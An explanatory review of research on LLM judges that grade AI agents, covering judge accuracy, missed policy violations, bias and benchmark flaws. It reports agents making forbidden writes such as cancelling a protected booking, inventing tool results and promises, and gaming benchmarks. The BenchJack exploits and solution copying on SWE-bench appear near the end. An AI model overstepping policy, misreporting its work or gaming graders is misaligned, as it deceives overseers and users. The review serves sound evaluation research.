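Using a program made it possible to check 321,648 evaluations, but the results therefore don't measure agreement with people. To test the program, one annotator marked 120 of the difficult records and agreed with it on 92.7% of the marks. Agreement on arguments was only 82.5%, because the program penalizes optional extras that the tools allow. This disagreement affects which judge looks best, since QwQ-32B was closest to the program and GPT-OSS-120B was closest to the annotator.

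Judges did worse when the requests were vaguer, even though the correct calls stayed the same. Without a reference answer, QwQ-32B's alignment fell from 95.6% on easy requests to 84.4% on hard ones when it graded Llama 3.3 70B, and from 86.7% to 69.7% when it graded SmolLM3 3B, a much weaker model. Using a stronger judge helped little. On hard requests without a reference, the six judges' alignment differed by at most 4.3 points, whichever model they graded.

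Giving the judge the correct sequence raised alignment for some judges and lowered it for others. QwQ-32B's alignment on SmolLM3's hard cases rose from 69.7% to 77.2%. But across the whole study, GPT-5.4's alignment fell by 1.5 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro's by 3.9, mainly because of their marks for order. Verma and colleagues suggest that these judges treated the reference order as the only acceptable one. The program also deducts marks for a different order, so the judges must have deducted more. For example, if three of four calls are in the expected position, the program gives 0.75, but a strict judge might give 0.

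To test this explanation, the researchers gave judges a reference from an unrelated request. Gemini's alignment on Llama's hard cases was 78.9% with the right reference, 78.9% with the wrong one and 84.6% with none. They conclude that Gemini was anchored to the reference. But if Gemini had compared each answer with an unrelated reference, it should have given almost everything low marks, and its alignment should have fallen sharply. The identical results suggest that having any reference, right or wrong, made Gemini stricter.

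In the MT-Bench experiment, by contrast, giving GPT-4 a reference solution greatly reduced its false passes on mathematics questions. Each of those questions had one right answer, while a set of tool calls may have several valid orders. A benchmark designer can allow for this by telling the judge which parts of the reference are essential.

Rubrics affected alignment more than most other changes did, but not consistently. When Qwen3-32B graded Llama's work, a rubric with separate criteria for the four points raised alignment by 4.8 to 6.5 points over a free-form prompt. When QwQ-32B graded SmolLM3's work, the rubric raised alignment by 3.9 points on easy requests but lowered it by 0.8 on hard ones. Asking QwQ-32B to reason before answering changed its alignment by at most 0.3 points.

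The starting score set in the prompt mattered more than reasoning. When no reference was available, the standard instructions told judges to start from full marks. Starting from half marks instead raised alignment on hard requests by 4.1 and 5.6 points for the two weakest models' work, but by no more than one point for the other three. Starting from full marks does little harm when most of the work is good, but it inflates the scores of weak agents.

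Grading without a reference may make judges agree with each other for the wrong reason. Pairs of judges gave the same mark 92.6% of the time without a reference and 79.1% of the time with one. Verma and colleagues attribute the difference to instructions that pushed the judges towards the same marks, rather than to real consensus. But kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was also higher without a reference (0.56 against 0.42), so a shared tendency to give high marks probably doesn't explain all of the difference.

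### Why the figures differ

Agreement rates vary partly because some benchmarks compare human and automated grades on single rubric items, while others compare verdicts on whole tasks. A rubric item such as "the email explains the 10% deduction" covers one narrow point in one piece of text. A verdict on a whole web task may depend on dozens of actions, and the graders first have to agree on what counts as success. The 95% agreement on Claw-Eval's items is therefore not directly comparable to the 69.5% implied by the audit of LiveMCPBench's verdicts.

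Studies also differ in the evidence they give the judge and the human graders. Ma and colleagues gave their annotators exactly the same information as the judge, which fairly tests how well the judge uses its evidence. But this can't show whether the evidence was sufficient, since the same email about a refund that the agent never issued could mislead them both. In the audit, the experts had the tool calls and the changes in the environment, while the MCP-Atlas judge had only the final answer. Some of their disagreements could therefore reflect missing evidence instead of poor judgment. In *iPrefBench*, the judge had the advantage, because its prompt included the simulated user's hidden preferences, which are in effect an answer key.

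The choice of cases can raise or lower agreement without any change to the judge. Clear successes and failures are easy to grade, so a sample full of them will produce high agreement. In *AgentJudgeBench*, for example, alignment was lower on hard requests than on easy ones. A useful check would include several agents of different strengths, enough borderline runs, and published counts of false passes and false fails.

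Those counts matter because judges with similar agreement can make opposite mistakes. Ma and colleagues compared four judges of agents' work with the majority vote of three annotators on 100 runs, of which the majority passed 44:

| Judge | Agreement | Kappa | False passes | False fails | Runs passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 397B | 87% | 0.74 | 10 | 3 | 51 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86% | 0.71 | 2 | 12 | 34 |
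| Gemini 3 Flash | 84% | 0.68 | 9 | 7 | 46 |
| GPT-5.4 | 80% | 0.58 | 2 | 18 | 28 |

Qwen had the highest kappa, but Ma and colleagues chose Sonnet because they would rather underestimate agents than pass bad work. Gemini misgraded 16 runs, but its pass rate was closest to the human one because its false passes and false fails nearly cancelled out.

Disagreement between human graders limits how high these figures can sensibly go. When Lù and colleagues had a second expert label one agent's WebArena runs, the two agreed on 89.3% of them. Pairs of annotators in the MM-ToolSandBox study also agreed 89.3% of the time on average, with a kappa of 0.78. So experts disagree on roughly one run in ten, and a judge can't match both of them on those runs.

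Ma and colleagues conclude that their judge, with a kappa of 0.71, is close to this human ceiling. The comparison favors the judge, because they measured the annotators against each other but measured the judge against a majority vote, which is less noisy than one person's opinion. The published agreement rates imply that the three annotators split two to one on 16 of the 100 runs, so annotators agreed with the majority about 95% of the time on average, compared with 86% for the judge. The 95% is slightly inflated because each annotator's vote helped form the majority. A fairer comparison would measure the judge against each annotator separately.

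## What does a judge miss when it reads only the transcript?

A transcript is the written record of an agent's trajectory. Companies that run agents for customers often have little else to grade them by, because nobody has written down the correct outcome of each request. But some of what an agent does never appears in the transcript, and a judge can overlook or excuse what does. Two studies from 2026 measured the problem by having a transcript judge and a stricter grader score the same runs.

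### Claw-Eval's test of a transcript judge

Ye and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Flash the full transcript of each run, including every tool call, along with the source code of the task's grader. They withheld the services' audit logs and the snapshot of the final state. They compared the judge's findings with those of Claw-Eval's hybrid grading on more than 2,000 runs by five models.

The judge missed 44% of the safety violations that hybrid grading detected (12 of 27) and 13% of the robustness failures (15 of 118). Robustness failures are easier to notice because they often leave an error code in the transcript. The counts are small, so the true miss rate could plausibly be from 28% to 63% for safety and from 8% to 20% for robustness.

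Missing evidence explains only some of these misses. Hybrid grading finds safety violations by checking the details of tool calls against a rule, and the judge had both the tool calls and the code that contains the rule. If the kettle task forbids emailing the manufacturer, a program that checks each email's recipient will catch the violation every time. The judge didn't apply such rules reliably, and it sometimes made excuses for the agent.

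Other violations were visible only in the logs or the final files. Ye and colleagues don't report how many of the 12 fell into each group, and they didn't test the same judge with the logs added. More evidence would help a judge catch violations that the transcript doesn't show, but catching the ones it overlooked in the transcript would require a program or a better judge.

The paper calls this judge "trajectory-opaque", which is misleading because the judge had the whole trajectory in written form. A judge that received only the agent's final answer might miss far more than 44%.

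### The blinded human review

The comparison alone can't show which grader was right, so Ye and colleagues had two people review all 27 disputed cases. The reviewers had the transcript, logs, snapshot and any files the agent made, but didn't know which grader had flagged a case. The team also mixed in 100 cases on which the graders agreed.

| Cases | Number | Reviewers agreed with hybrid grading | Reviewers agreed with the judge |
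|---|---|---|---|
| Safety, flagged only by hybrid grading | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| Robustness, flagged only by hybrid grading | 15 | 13 | 1 |
| Flagged by both | 50 | 47 | 47 |
| Flagged by neither | 50 | 48 | 48 |

The reviewers clearly favored hybrid grading on the disputed cases. One of the 15 robustness cases is unexplained, because a yes-or-no label should match one grader or the other. Hybrid grading had flagged every disputed case and the judge had flagged none of them, so the review can't show how often the judge raised false alarms or whether it caught any real violations that hybrid grading missed.

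The last row suggests that both graders miss some problems. The reviewers found a violation or failure in two of the 50 cases that neither grader had flagged. If that rate held across 2,000 runs, about 80 problems would go undetected. This estimate is rough because it rests on only two cases, and the team chose the 100 extra cases to match the disputed ones, so they may not be typical.

Twelve missed violations would barely change a benchmark's average, but they matter a lot to someone who wants to know whether an agent is safe to use.

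### The agent that cancelled a protected booking

In one run of tau2-bench, a customer asks an airline agent to cancel a reservation. The airline's policy doesn't allow the cancellation, but the agent calls `cancel_reservation` anyway, the database records the change, and the conversation ends politely. An LLM judge that reads only the transcript passes the run, while the benchmark's grader fails it because the final database differs from the target.

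Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, found that this kind of disagreement was common. The study, from November, covered 2,160 runs by GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini on 50 airline tasks and 40 retail ones. Four graders scored every run:

- **State scoring**, the benchmark's own method, compares the final database and the required actions with a target.
- **The judge**, GPT-4.1 mini, reads the transcript and decides whether the run passes.
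- **The judge with the policy** also receives the company's policy document.
- **The write check** compares two facts, whether the task called for a change to the data and whether the agent made one. It uses no model.

The judge without the policy gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time when it graded the same run twice, but it agreed with state scoring on only 56.2% of runs. It passed 929 of the 1,007 runs that state scoring failed, and failed only 17 of the runs that state scoring passed.

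Two annotators labelled 120 of the runs to find out which grader was right. They saw the policy, the transcript and the changes to the data, but not the graders' verdicts. They judged whether the agent had handled the task correctly, whether it had followed the policy, and whether it had been right to change the data or leave it alone.

In 11 of these runs, the agent made a forbidden write, meaning that it changed the data when it should not have. The judge passed all 11, with or without the policy. Im had shortened the judge's transcripts, so the judge might have missed something that was cut. But with the full transcripts, it still passed 10 without the policy and all 11 with it.

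In the airline example, the full transcript includes the call to `cancel_reservation`, so the action wasn't hidden from the judge. Without the policy, a judge may have no way to tell that the cancellation is forbidden. This judge had the policy too, but still didn't connect the call to the rule it broke.

A judge that reads only the transcript could make an unsafe agent look reliable. According to the write check, agents without extra safeguards made forbidden writes in 19.3% of airline runs and 0.8% of retail runs. The airline tasks more often involve requests that the agent should refuse.

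### A stronger judge, with and without the policy

GPT-4.1 mini is a small model from 2025, so Im also tried two stronger judges on the 120 labelled runs. One was GPT-4.1 and the other was GPT-5.6 Sol, a newer reasoning model. All the judges in this table read full transcripts:

| Grader | Forbidden writes passed (of 11) | Wrong decisions about the data caught (of 53) | Fully correct runs failed (of 55) |
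|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 10 | 6 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1 mini with policy | 11 | 7 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 9 | 14 | 4 |
| GPT-4.1 with policy | 10 | 10 | 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 34 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with policy | 0 | 51 | 40 |
| Write check | 0 | 24 | 2 |
| State scoring | 0 | 40 | 9 |

The 53 wrong decisions include the forbidden writes, as well as required changes that the agent never made or made incorrectly.

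Sol did better partly because it passed fewer runs overall. It failed more correct runs than GPT-4.1 mini did, but the increase in wrong decisions caught was much larger. Sol didn't have the policy, so it presumably relied on clues in the transcript, such as an agent looking up a fare's conditions and then ignoring them. It still passed 6 of the 11 forbidden writes.

With the policy, Sol caught all 11, but it also failed 40 of the 55 runs that the annotators considered correct in every respect. The policy made it stricter but no better at telling good runs from bad ones. One measure of that ability is the share of wrong decisions a judge catches minus the share of correct runs it fails. For Sol, this fell from 44 points without the policy to 23 with it.

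Im's experiment doesn't establish why the policy had this effect, but the annotators' instructions suggest one explanation. Annotators counted a run as compliant if its final state followed the policy, even if the agent had made a mistake and corrected it. Im gave the judge the policy document but not these instructions. A long policy contains many procedural rules, so a strict reader can find a mistake in almost any conversation. Some of the 40 failed runs may have contained only mistakes that the annotators were told to overlook.

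The write check caught all 11 forbidden writes without using a model, but it couldn't have missed any. Im counted a run among the 11 only if the agent had made a change in a task that called for none, which is what the check detects. Its performance on all 53 wrong decisions is more informative. It caught 24, and in 25 of the 29 it missed, the agent was supposed to change something but made the wrong change or made it at the wrong time.

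Unlike the judges, the write check also relies on the benchmark author's decision about whether the policy allows a change. Making that decision is often the hardest part of the task. A company could make these decisions in advance for common requests, but many real requests depend on details that nobody can list beforehand.

### Errors in the yardsticks

State scoring is sometimes wrong too. It matched the annotators' verdicts on whether the agent had handled the task correctly in an estimated 81.8% of all runs, wrongly passing 7.0% and wrongly failing 11.2%. The audit of 496 tasks also found that strict state checks fail some good work.

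These errors explain only part of the judge's disagreement with state scoring. If state scoring wrongly failed 11.2% of the 2,160 runs, it wrongly failed about 240. Even if the judge was right to pass all of them, roughly 690 of its 929 disputed passes would still be wrong.

The evidence on policy compliance is much weaker, because the annotators often disagreed about it. In the first round they gave the same answer on 65% of runs, with a kappa of 0.32. After they met to clarify the rules and labelled the runs again, agreement rose to 74%. Kappa barely changed, at 0.31, because both annotators now called more runs compliant, which raised the agreement expected by chance. Their kappa was 0.69 on whether the agent had handled the task correctly.

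No automated grader did better on policy compliance than a rule that calls every run compliant. That rule matched the final human labels on an estimated 68.8% of runs, while the four main graders ranged from 59.5% to 67.2%. Sol, when given the policy, matched them on 46.0%. Two people given the same policy disagreed too often for their labels to support a ranking of graders, and Im doesn't offer one.

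The study is also limited because all its judges came from OpenAI and its two annotators were Im and a colleague. Judges from other companies might do better, and so might judges given a prompt that explains which policy violations matter.

### A repeatable verdict can be wrong every time

A verdict is repeatable if the judge gives it again when grading the same run, and valid if it reflects what the benchmark is supposed to measure. Repeatable verdicts can still be invalid. For example, a judge that passes every run is repeatable, but its verdicts are useless because they don't distinguish successful runs from failed ones.

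Im's main judge passed nearly everything, 95.6% of all runs. A judge that passed runs at random at about that rate would agree with itself roughly 90% of the time, so the main judge's 98.2% self-agreement shows real consistency but is less impressive than it looks. The main judge agreed with state scoring on 56.2% of runs, only slightly more than the 53.4% that a judge would have reached by passing everything. Cohen's kappa for the agreement with state scoring, calculated from the published counts, is about 0.07.

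Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, tested how judges respond to edited texts. A good judge should keep its verdict when an edit makes no relevant difference, such as replacing "refunded" with "paid back", and change it when the edit matters, such as replacing "$72" with "$80". The judges that were steadiest under irrelevant edits scored 0.945 for keeping their verdicts but only 0.319 for responding to relevant changes.

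Norman, Rivera and Hughes reached a similar conclusion in *Reliability without Validity* (2026), based on 541,000 judgments by 21 models. Judges that gave consistent verdicts often had a strong position bias, meaning the order of the answers affected which one they preferred. Neither study examined agents' tool use, but both show that consistency is weak evidence of accuracy.

Agreement between judges can also be misleading. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) describes a test of several agents working together, in which a judge looked for statements that contradicted the facts. When an agent reported a teammate's mistake, the judge counted the report as a false claim by that agent. Three capable judges produced the same error when the researchers scored their labels in the same way. The error came from the question the judges were given, so a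 better judge would not have fixed it.

People can also be consistently wrong. The three annotators in Gurram's study agreed unanimously on 91 of 100 runs, with a kappa of 0.88. But they disagreed with the checking program in 18 cases, and the recomputed tool results did not support them in any of these. In four of the cases, the agent had rightly refused to act, for example because a calendar slot was already taken. The annotators marked the refusal wrong because the reference was written as if the action had happened.

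### What the judge is told to check

A judge can do very well from a transcript under the right conditions. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, built a simulated refund desk with a written procedure, much like the kettle example. The agent must verify the customer, look up the order, read the policy, check that the order qualifies, issue the refund and reply. A script carried out the procedure perfectly, and a program then inserted one fault into each run, such as skipping the eligibility check. Mohammadi compared the resulting 300 faulty runs with the clean runs they came from.

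In 200 of the faulty runs, the final reply was identical to the one in the matching clean run. A judge that received only the customer's request and the reply couldn't tell the faulty runs from the clean ones. It flagged between 34% and 76% of the faulty runs, depending on the type of fault, but was just as likely to flag the matching clean runs. When the same model was given the full transcript and told to check each step, it flagged all 200 faulty runs and none of 100 clean ones.

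This result is much better than Claw-Eval's, but the task was much easier. Each clean run had six steps, the judge had the exact procedure, and each faulty run contained a single planted error. Mohammadi also tried the step-checking judge on 60 runs by a real agent. A checking program found faults in 13 of them, and the judge caught only 6. In the seven it missed, the agent stopped after looking up the order and then replied as if it had settled the matter.

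The judge's instructions also affected what it noticed. When it saw every step but was told to judge only the reply, it still flagged every refund that the agent issued without the eligibility check or for the wrong amount. But it flagged only 6 of the 50 runs in which the agent looked up the order a second time instead of reading the policy. The judge told to check every step flagged all 50.

Telling the judge to check the steps made it miss a different kind of error. In 50 runs, the program added a false promise to an otherwise correct reply, such as "I have also cancelled the subscription linked to this order" when no tool had cancelled anything. The judge went through all six steps, found that the agent had followed the procedure, and passed the run with a stated confidence of 0.92. There were four false promises in all. The judge caught one of them, an apology with a voucher, in all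 8 of its runs, but caught the other three in only 1 of 42 runs.

A majority vote of three verdicts didn't help, because most misses were unanimous. The results come from one judge, Qwen2.5 14B, and four invented sentences, so the exact rates may not apply elsewhere. They suggest asking separately whether every claim in the reply matches a tool result, though Mohammadi didn't test that check.

### Results from tools that never ran

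An agent can invent the result of a tool call. Gurram measured how often 13 models did this with simulated calendar, weather, medical and shopping tools. A rule flagged runs in which the agent had received no tool output but still reported a result.

The rates ranged from 0% for GPT-4o and Qwen2.5 7B to 42.5% for Hermes 3 8B, with Gemini 2.0 Flash at 38.5%. They are probably too low, because the rule missed about a third of the cases that an LLM judge identified.

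The harness was largely to blame because it discarded any tool call that came with a final answer. This happened in 462 of the 469 runs in which a proprietary model executed no call. Qwen2.5 14B called tools in 61% of its runs in this harness but in 93.5% with a standard function-calling interface. The figures therefore reflect the harness's bad design more than how often models invent results in general.

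In a smaller test on different tasks, four OpenAI models gave confident answers without a successful tool call in 13.8% of runs with simulated tools and 11.6% with real ones, so the simulated tools were not the main cause. All these models are now old, and newer ones may behave differently.

A program can catch this kind of invention by checking whether a call ran, but a judge that reads only the final answer can't. Gurram also had three LLM judges vote on the runs with a swapped argument in the first tool call. The checking program found that the swap raised the share of wrong results by 22.0 percentage points, but the judges put the rise at only 2.5. For DeepSeek-V3, the program found a rise of 32.6 points and the judges found a fall of 6.3. The judges compared each answer with a description of the task, so they couldn't tell whether a temperature or a price came from the right call.

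A judge with the full transcript could notice the missing call, but it might believe the agent anyway. Lù and colleagues describe a judge that credited a web agent with buying the cheapest suitable cereal when no purchase had gone through. In other cases, the agent's reasoning persuaded the judge that a step had worked.

### Long transcripts

Judges may also lose track of what happened in a long run. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) compared LLM judges with the majority vote of three annotators on 200 runs by coding agents. Gemini 3 Flash agreed with the annotators on 92.5% to 96.5% of runs for fairly narrow questions, such as whether the agent had read the necessary files or made unnecessary changes to its environment. Agreement fell to 72.0% on whether the agent had done what the task required, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 did slightly worse there.

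Do and colleagues attribute the judges' mistakes to having to follow every action through a long log and work out the combined result. This is plausible, but they didn't compare short logs with long ones. The judges also used the logs to answer the narrower questions, some of which may have been easier because the answer was nearly always no. In more than half of the setups, for example, Gemini flagged fewer than 5% of runs for wasting computing resources.

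In Im's study, giving the main judge full transcripts instead of shortened ones changed its verdict on only 8 of 120 runs and didn't significantly improve its accuracy. But the longest transcript had about 26,000 characters, which is short compared with the record of an agent that works for hours.

Cutting a transcript short can itself cause harm. In some of Im's runs, a second model had to approve each change before the agent could make it, but this model received only the first 800 characters of each recent message. Almost 60% of the retail tool results were longer than that. In one retail run, the order's status appeared at character 950 of a tool result, so the model rejected a legitimate change five times. The system then ended the run without changing the order, and the judge passed the run because the conversation was polite.

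Designers who shorten transcripts to save money therefore need to check what they are removing. They can also let the judge look up the evidence it needs. Shi and colleagues found that their DeepSeek judge became more accurate with more turns to explore the environment, and that extra turns helped most when it had very few to begin with. Supplying more evidence at once was less reliable. On office documents, giving a judge both a screenshot and a text outline of the screen worked best for Excel but not for Word.

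## Do judges favour some agents, or reward work that was not done?

A judge that is equally lenient with every agent will usually still rank them in the right order. The ranking is less accurate when a judge's errors depend on whose work it is grading, or on features that have little to do with quality. In a 2023 study of chatbot answers, Zheng and colleagues reported that judges tended to favour longer answers, answers in a particular position, and answers they had written themselves. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) puts the early estimates at 5–15% for position and 10–25% for self-preference, and adds that judges reward a confident tone even when the content is wrong.

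Those findings mostly concern fluent text. An agent's work also includes tool calls, and Verma and colleagues point out that the structure of a tool call is either right or wrong. A coded check on the $72 refund gives the same result however polished the agent's email is. Bias is therefore a risk mainly for criteria that only a judge can grade, such as the quality of advice.

### Length and presentation

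Recent measurements of length bias disagree. *Reliability without Validity* found almost none on MT-Bench questions, where the largest value among 21 judges was 0.010. *Judging the Judges* (2026) compared answers with versions padded with filler. Gemini and Llama judges preferred the longer versions, by 0.24 to 0.44 on a scale where 0 means no preference. A Claude judge leaned towards the shorter ones (−0.12), and GPT-4o was nearly neutral (−0.04). Judges that also grade images may be more susceptible, since *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) found that length affected them more than order did. Benchmark designers therefore have to test the judge they plan to use.

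The best evidence on agents comes from customer service. In *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (Ng, Hong and colleagues, 2026), seven models handled complaints from simulated customers, and GPT-5 scored the conversations from 1 to 5. Agents that wrote twice as many words scored about 0.2 points lower overall and 0.4 points lower on how well they treated the customer.

The low score may reflect poor service rather than length, because conversations that go badly also tend to run longer. A direct test would be to add filler to a finished conversation and grade it again.

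Presentation can cause judging errors too, as with the web agents whose reasoning led a judge to mark a failed step as successful. Agents also run in different harnesses, which may format the same work differently.

### Order of presentation

The order of the answers matters most when a judge compares two side by side. *BabelJudge* (KC, 2026) cites an early study in which a model's win rate changed by up to 25 percentage points depending on which answer came first. Some newer judges are much less affected by order. In *Reliability without Validity*, position bias averaged 0.020 for three Anthropic models and was 0.004 for Kimi K2.5.

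The usual remedy is to ask the judge twice, swapping the order of the answers the second time. But *Judging the Judges* found that swapping lowered the accuracy of three models by 6.5 to 11.1 points on items designed to mislead judges.

Claw-Eval and MCP-Atlas avoid the problem by grading each run separately.

### Preference for a judge's own work

A judge may give its own work high marks because the work is good. To separate bias from quality, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, used tasks that a program could grade and looked only at criteria that an output had failed. They divided the rate at which a judge wrongly passed its own failures by the rate at which it wrongly passed those of unrelated models. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference.

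On programming problems, the ratio was 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 6.0 for GPT-oss-120B and 20.2 for GPT-5. GPT-5's ratio was high partly because it made few mistakes of any kind, grading 97% of the criteria correctly. But when the researchers compared only outputs of similar difficulty, its ratio was still between 7 and 15 in three of four groups.

Self-preference can also change overall scores. On HealthBench, a test of medical advice, GPT-5 raised its own score by more than 4 points out of 100, and the small model Gemma 3 4B raised its own by nearly 11. Self-preference was stronger on criteria about communication than on those about accuracy. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no clear self-preference on HealthBench, but its judgments were compared with a majority vote of five judges that included Sonnet itself, so the method would tend to hide its bias.

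Other researchers think much apparent self-preference comes from how people measure it. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had ten models each choose 20 story elements from a list of 200. The elements were already written, so a judge couldn't recognize its own wording. Seven of the ten models rated their own selections higher on average. But the average effect was only 0.003 points on a seven-point scale after the researchers adjusted for the quality of the selections and the strictness of the judges, and excluded two judges that barely distinguished between selections.

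Labels had a much larger effect. Judges scored a selection 0.29 to 0.57 points higher when the prompt labelled it as their own than when the prompt labelled it as another language model's, whether or not the label was true.

The two studies don't necessarily conflict, because only the programming problems contained errors to overlook. A model may miss a bug in its own code for the same reason that it wrote the bug. Hiding the author's name would remove the effect of labels, but it wouldn't help when the judge and the author tend to miss the same errors.

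Ng and colleagues measured self-preference in agents' conversations by having four models grade the same complaints and comparing each judge's scores with those of the other three. Every judge favoured its own family most, with the preference ranging from 0.09 standard deviations for GPT-5 to 0.27 for Llama 3.3 70B. Yet all four ranked GPT-5 first and DeepSeek-V4-Pro second. Self-preference this small is unlikely to put a weak agent first, but it could change the order of two nearly equal agents.

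### One model in three roles

Claw-Eval's 38 dialogue tasks have exactly this problem. Ye and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.6 to play the client and to judge the conversations, and it was also one of the 14 agents they tested. These are the results for the four agents with the highest average scores:

| Agent | Average score | Tasks passed in all three runs | Tasks passed at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
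| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 81.9% | 25 | 34 |
| MiMo V2 Pro | 81.0% | 23 | 35 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.2% | 25 | 35 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 79.6% | 26 | 34 |

Opus ranked first for consistent passes, with a lead of one task, but fourth by average score, so any bias wasn't strong enough to put it first on every measure. A moderate bias would still matter because the scores are so close. If Opus had given itself a 4-point bonus, similar to GPT-5's on HealthBench, removing it would drop Opus to a tie for ninth. A preference for related models could also have helped Sonnet.

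The damage to the wider ranking is limited. Across the general and dialogue tasks, Opus consistently passed 140 and Sonnet 135. Four of those five extra tasks were general ones, judged by Gemini 3 Flash. Gemini 3 Flash was also one of the agents tested, but it finished ninth.

An Opus judge might prefer advice that resembles its own. Opus might also understand another Opus agent's questions more easily when it plays the client, and reveal hidden facts sooner. This second bias would be harder to detect because it would improve the conversation itself, so even a fair judge would give it a higher mark.

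The overlap also weakens one of Claw-Eval's main findings. Ye and colleagues report that the quality of an agent's questions explains 76% of the variation in consistent passes on these tasks. But the same judge gives both the marks for the questions and the marks that decide the passes, so some of this relationship would appear even if the judge were biased.

The judge's 94% agreement with human scores on 100 dialogue items makes large, widespread errors unlikely, but it is little evidence of whether the judge favours one agent. If the sample was spread evenly over 14 agents, only about seven items came from Opus, and the published figure doesn't show which agents the six mismatches involved. The comparison also can't show whether the client favoured Opus, because the human annotators graded conversations that had already taken place.

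Two experiments would settle the question:

1. **Change the judge.** People and judges from other companies grade the existing conversations without knowing which agent took part, with a large sample from each agent. If the Opus judge is biased, it will overrate Opus by more than it overrates the other agents.
2. **Change the client.** Every agent repeats the tasks with a client played by another model, while the judge stays the same. If the Opus client is biased, Opus will lose more than the other agents do.

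Ng and colleagues ran a version of the second experiment. When they replaced a GPT-5 customer with a DeepSeek one, the GPT-5 agent's score fell from 3.59 to 3.53 and the DeepSeek agent's stayed at 3.64. Repeated runs differ by about as much, so neither customer clearly favoured its own model. But the Gemini 2.5 Flash agent's score rose from 2.73 to 3.23 and the Qwen3-32B agent's fell from 3.09 to 2.78, which swapped their places in the ranking. The choice of customer can therefore affect agents unequally even without self-preference.

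*J-tau* also looked for favouritism in a simulated user. A user played by GLM-5.2 made no fewer errors with a GLM-5.2 agent than with other agents. Errors were common, however, and in 23.9% of conversations with the GLM-5.2 agent they were serious enough to affect the result.

Jain and Sandhu (2026), in *UserProxyBench*, kept GPT-5.5 as the agent on 375 business tasks and changed only the simulated user. The average score varied by 15.2 points. The simulated users' most common fault was giving information before the agent asked for it. In that study this had little effect on scores, but it could affect them greatly in Claw-Eval, where agents earn marks for drawing information out of the user.

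### Hiding the agent's identity and adding a second judge

Benchmark designers can prevent some of these biases by controlling what the judge sees. In *Evaluating Instrument-Centered AI Agents for Table-Top Science Experiments*, Cai, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested ten combinations of models and settings on 37 physics tasks with simulated laboratory instruments. Before grading, their software removed anything that identified the agent and rebuilt its work in a common format with its code, a timeline and its final response. The software also withheld the agent's private reasoning, which the commercial harnesses expose in different ways. The researchers told the judge, GPT-5.2, to put sound methods and correct numbers ahead of good explanations.

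A second judge, GPT-5.4, regraded 207 of the 1,850 runs on the same 0-to-4 scale. It gave 163 of them (79%) the same score as the first judge and was more lenient by 0.16 points on average. Both judges put the same two agents at the top and the same two at the bottom, but the order in the middle was less certain.

This is good evidence that the top and bottom of the ranking don't depend on one judge's quirks. It is weaker evidence against self-preference, because both judges came from OpenAI, as did the models in five of the ten combinations. The two judges also relied on the same first-stage review of the code, so any mistakes in it would have affected both. Cai and colleagues didn't grade the same runs with the names showing, so it is unclear how much the anonymous grading helped.

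An agent may still be recognizable after its name is removed. A simple program used by Chae and colleagues identified the right model from its choice of story elements alone 50.7% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. An agent's choice of tools could be just as distinctive. However, the judges in that study didn't favor their own selections when the labels were hidden.

A panel of judges from several companies should dilute any one judge's preferences. Pombal and colleagues found that a majority vote of five judges reduced self-preference without eliminating it. They also found that criteria on which the judges disagreed were more prone to self-preference, so designers could rewrite or drop those criteria.

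Designers can also assign different roles to separate agents. In *UniClawBench*, one agent does the task, a hidden one supervises and a third plays the user, so that the user's feedback doesn't leak the grading criteria. To prevent self-preference as well, these agents would have to use different models.

### Damaging good work to test the judge

Another way to test a judge is to damage good work in a known way and check whether the judge detects the damage. KC's *BabelJudge* does this by shortening an answer, scrambling its sentences, changing its numbers, removing names or adding repetition. The judge then compares the damaged answer with the original, in both orders. Nobody has to label the answers, because the original should always win.

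KC tested one small judge, Qwen2.5 7B, with ten original answers in each of four languages. In English, the judge chose the original 81.5% of the time, but it gave the same verdict after the two answers were swapped for only 63% of pairs. In Swahili, these figures fell to 66% and 48%. The judge preferred the repetitive version in 7.5% of English comparisons and 25% of Hindi ones, though each of these two percentages is based on only 40 judgments.

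*BabelJudge* also defines nine ways to damage an agent's trajectory, such as changing an argument, inserting an invented tool call or repeating steps. KC reports no results for these, so the evidence so far covers only text. Mohammadi's refund desk, where a judge looked for planted faults, comes closest to testing the method on agents.

The method would suit the kettle task well. A tester could change the refund call from $72 to $80, leave the email alone, and check whether the judge lowers the mark. Other kinds of damage need more care. Removing a step, for example, makes a trajectory worse only if the step was necessary, so a judge should not lower the mark when a redundant search is removed.

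### Marks gained through flaws in the benchmark

An agent can also score well because the benchmark is badly built. The agent may be able to access the reference answers, the grader may rely on results that the agent could have altered, or a judge may follow instructions addressed to the judge in the agent's output.

*Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents BenchJack, a system that directs a coding agent to look for such flaws. On ten popular agent benchmarks, including WebArena, BenchJack reported 219 flaws and found a way to exploit every benchmark. It achieved near-perfect scores on nine of them without solving a single task. The most damaging flaws affected every task at once, often because the benchmark didn't properly separate the agent from the grader. Flaws that let text influence a judge were generally among the less serious.

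Repairs worked only where the basic design was sound. The first round of repairs blocked almost all of the original exploits, but BenchJack then found new ones in most of the benchmarks. After three rounds on the four best-designed benchmarks, fewer than 10% of tasks were still exploitable. BenchJack could no longer exploit any tasks in WebArena or OSWorld, though a different auditor might. According to Wang and colleagues, the other benchmarks need to be redesigned.

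These results show what an agent could do if it tried to cheat. They don't measure how often agents cheat, though some do. The same paper reports that the coding model IQuest-Coder-V1 copied existing solutions for about a quarter of its correct answers on SWE-bench, a test of software repair.

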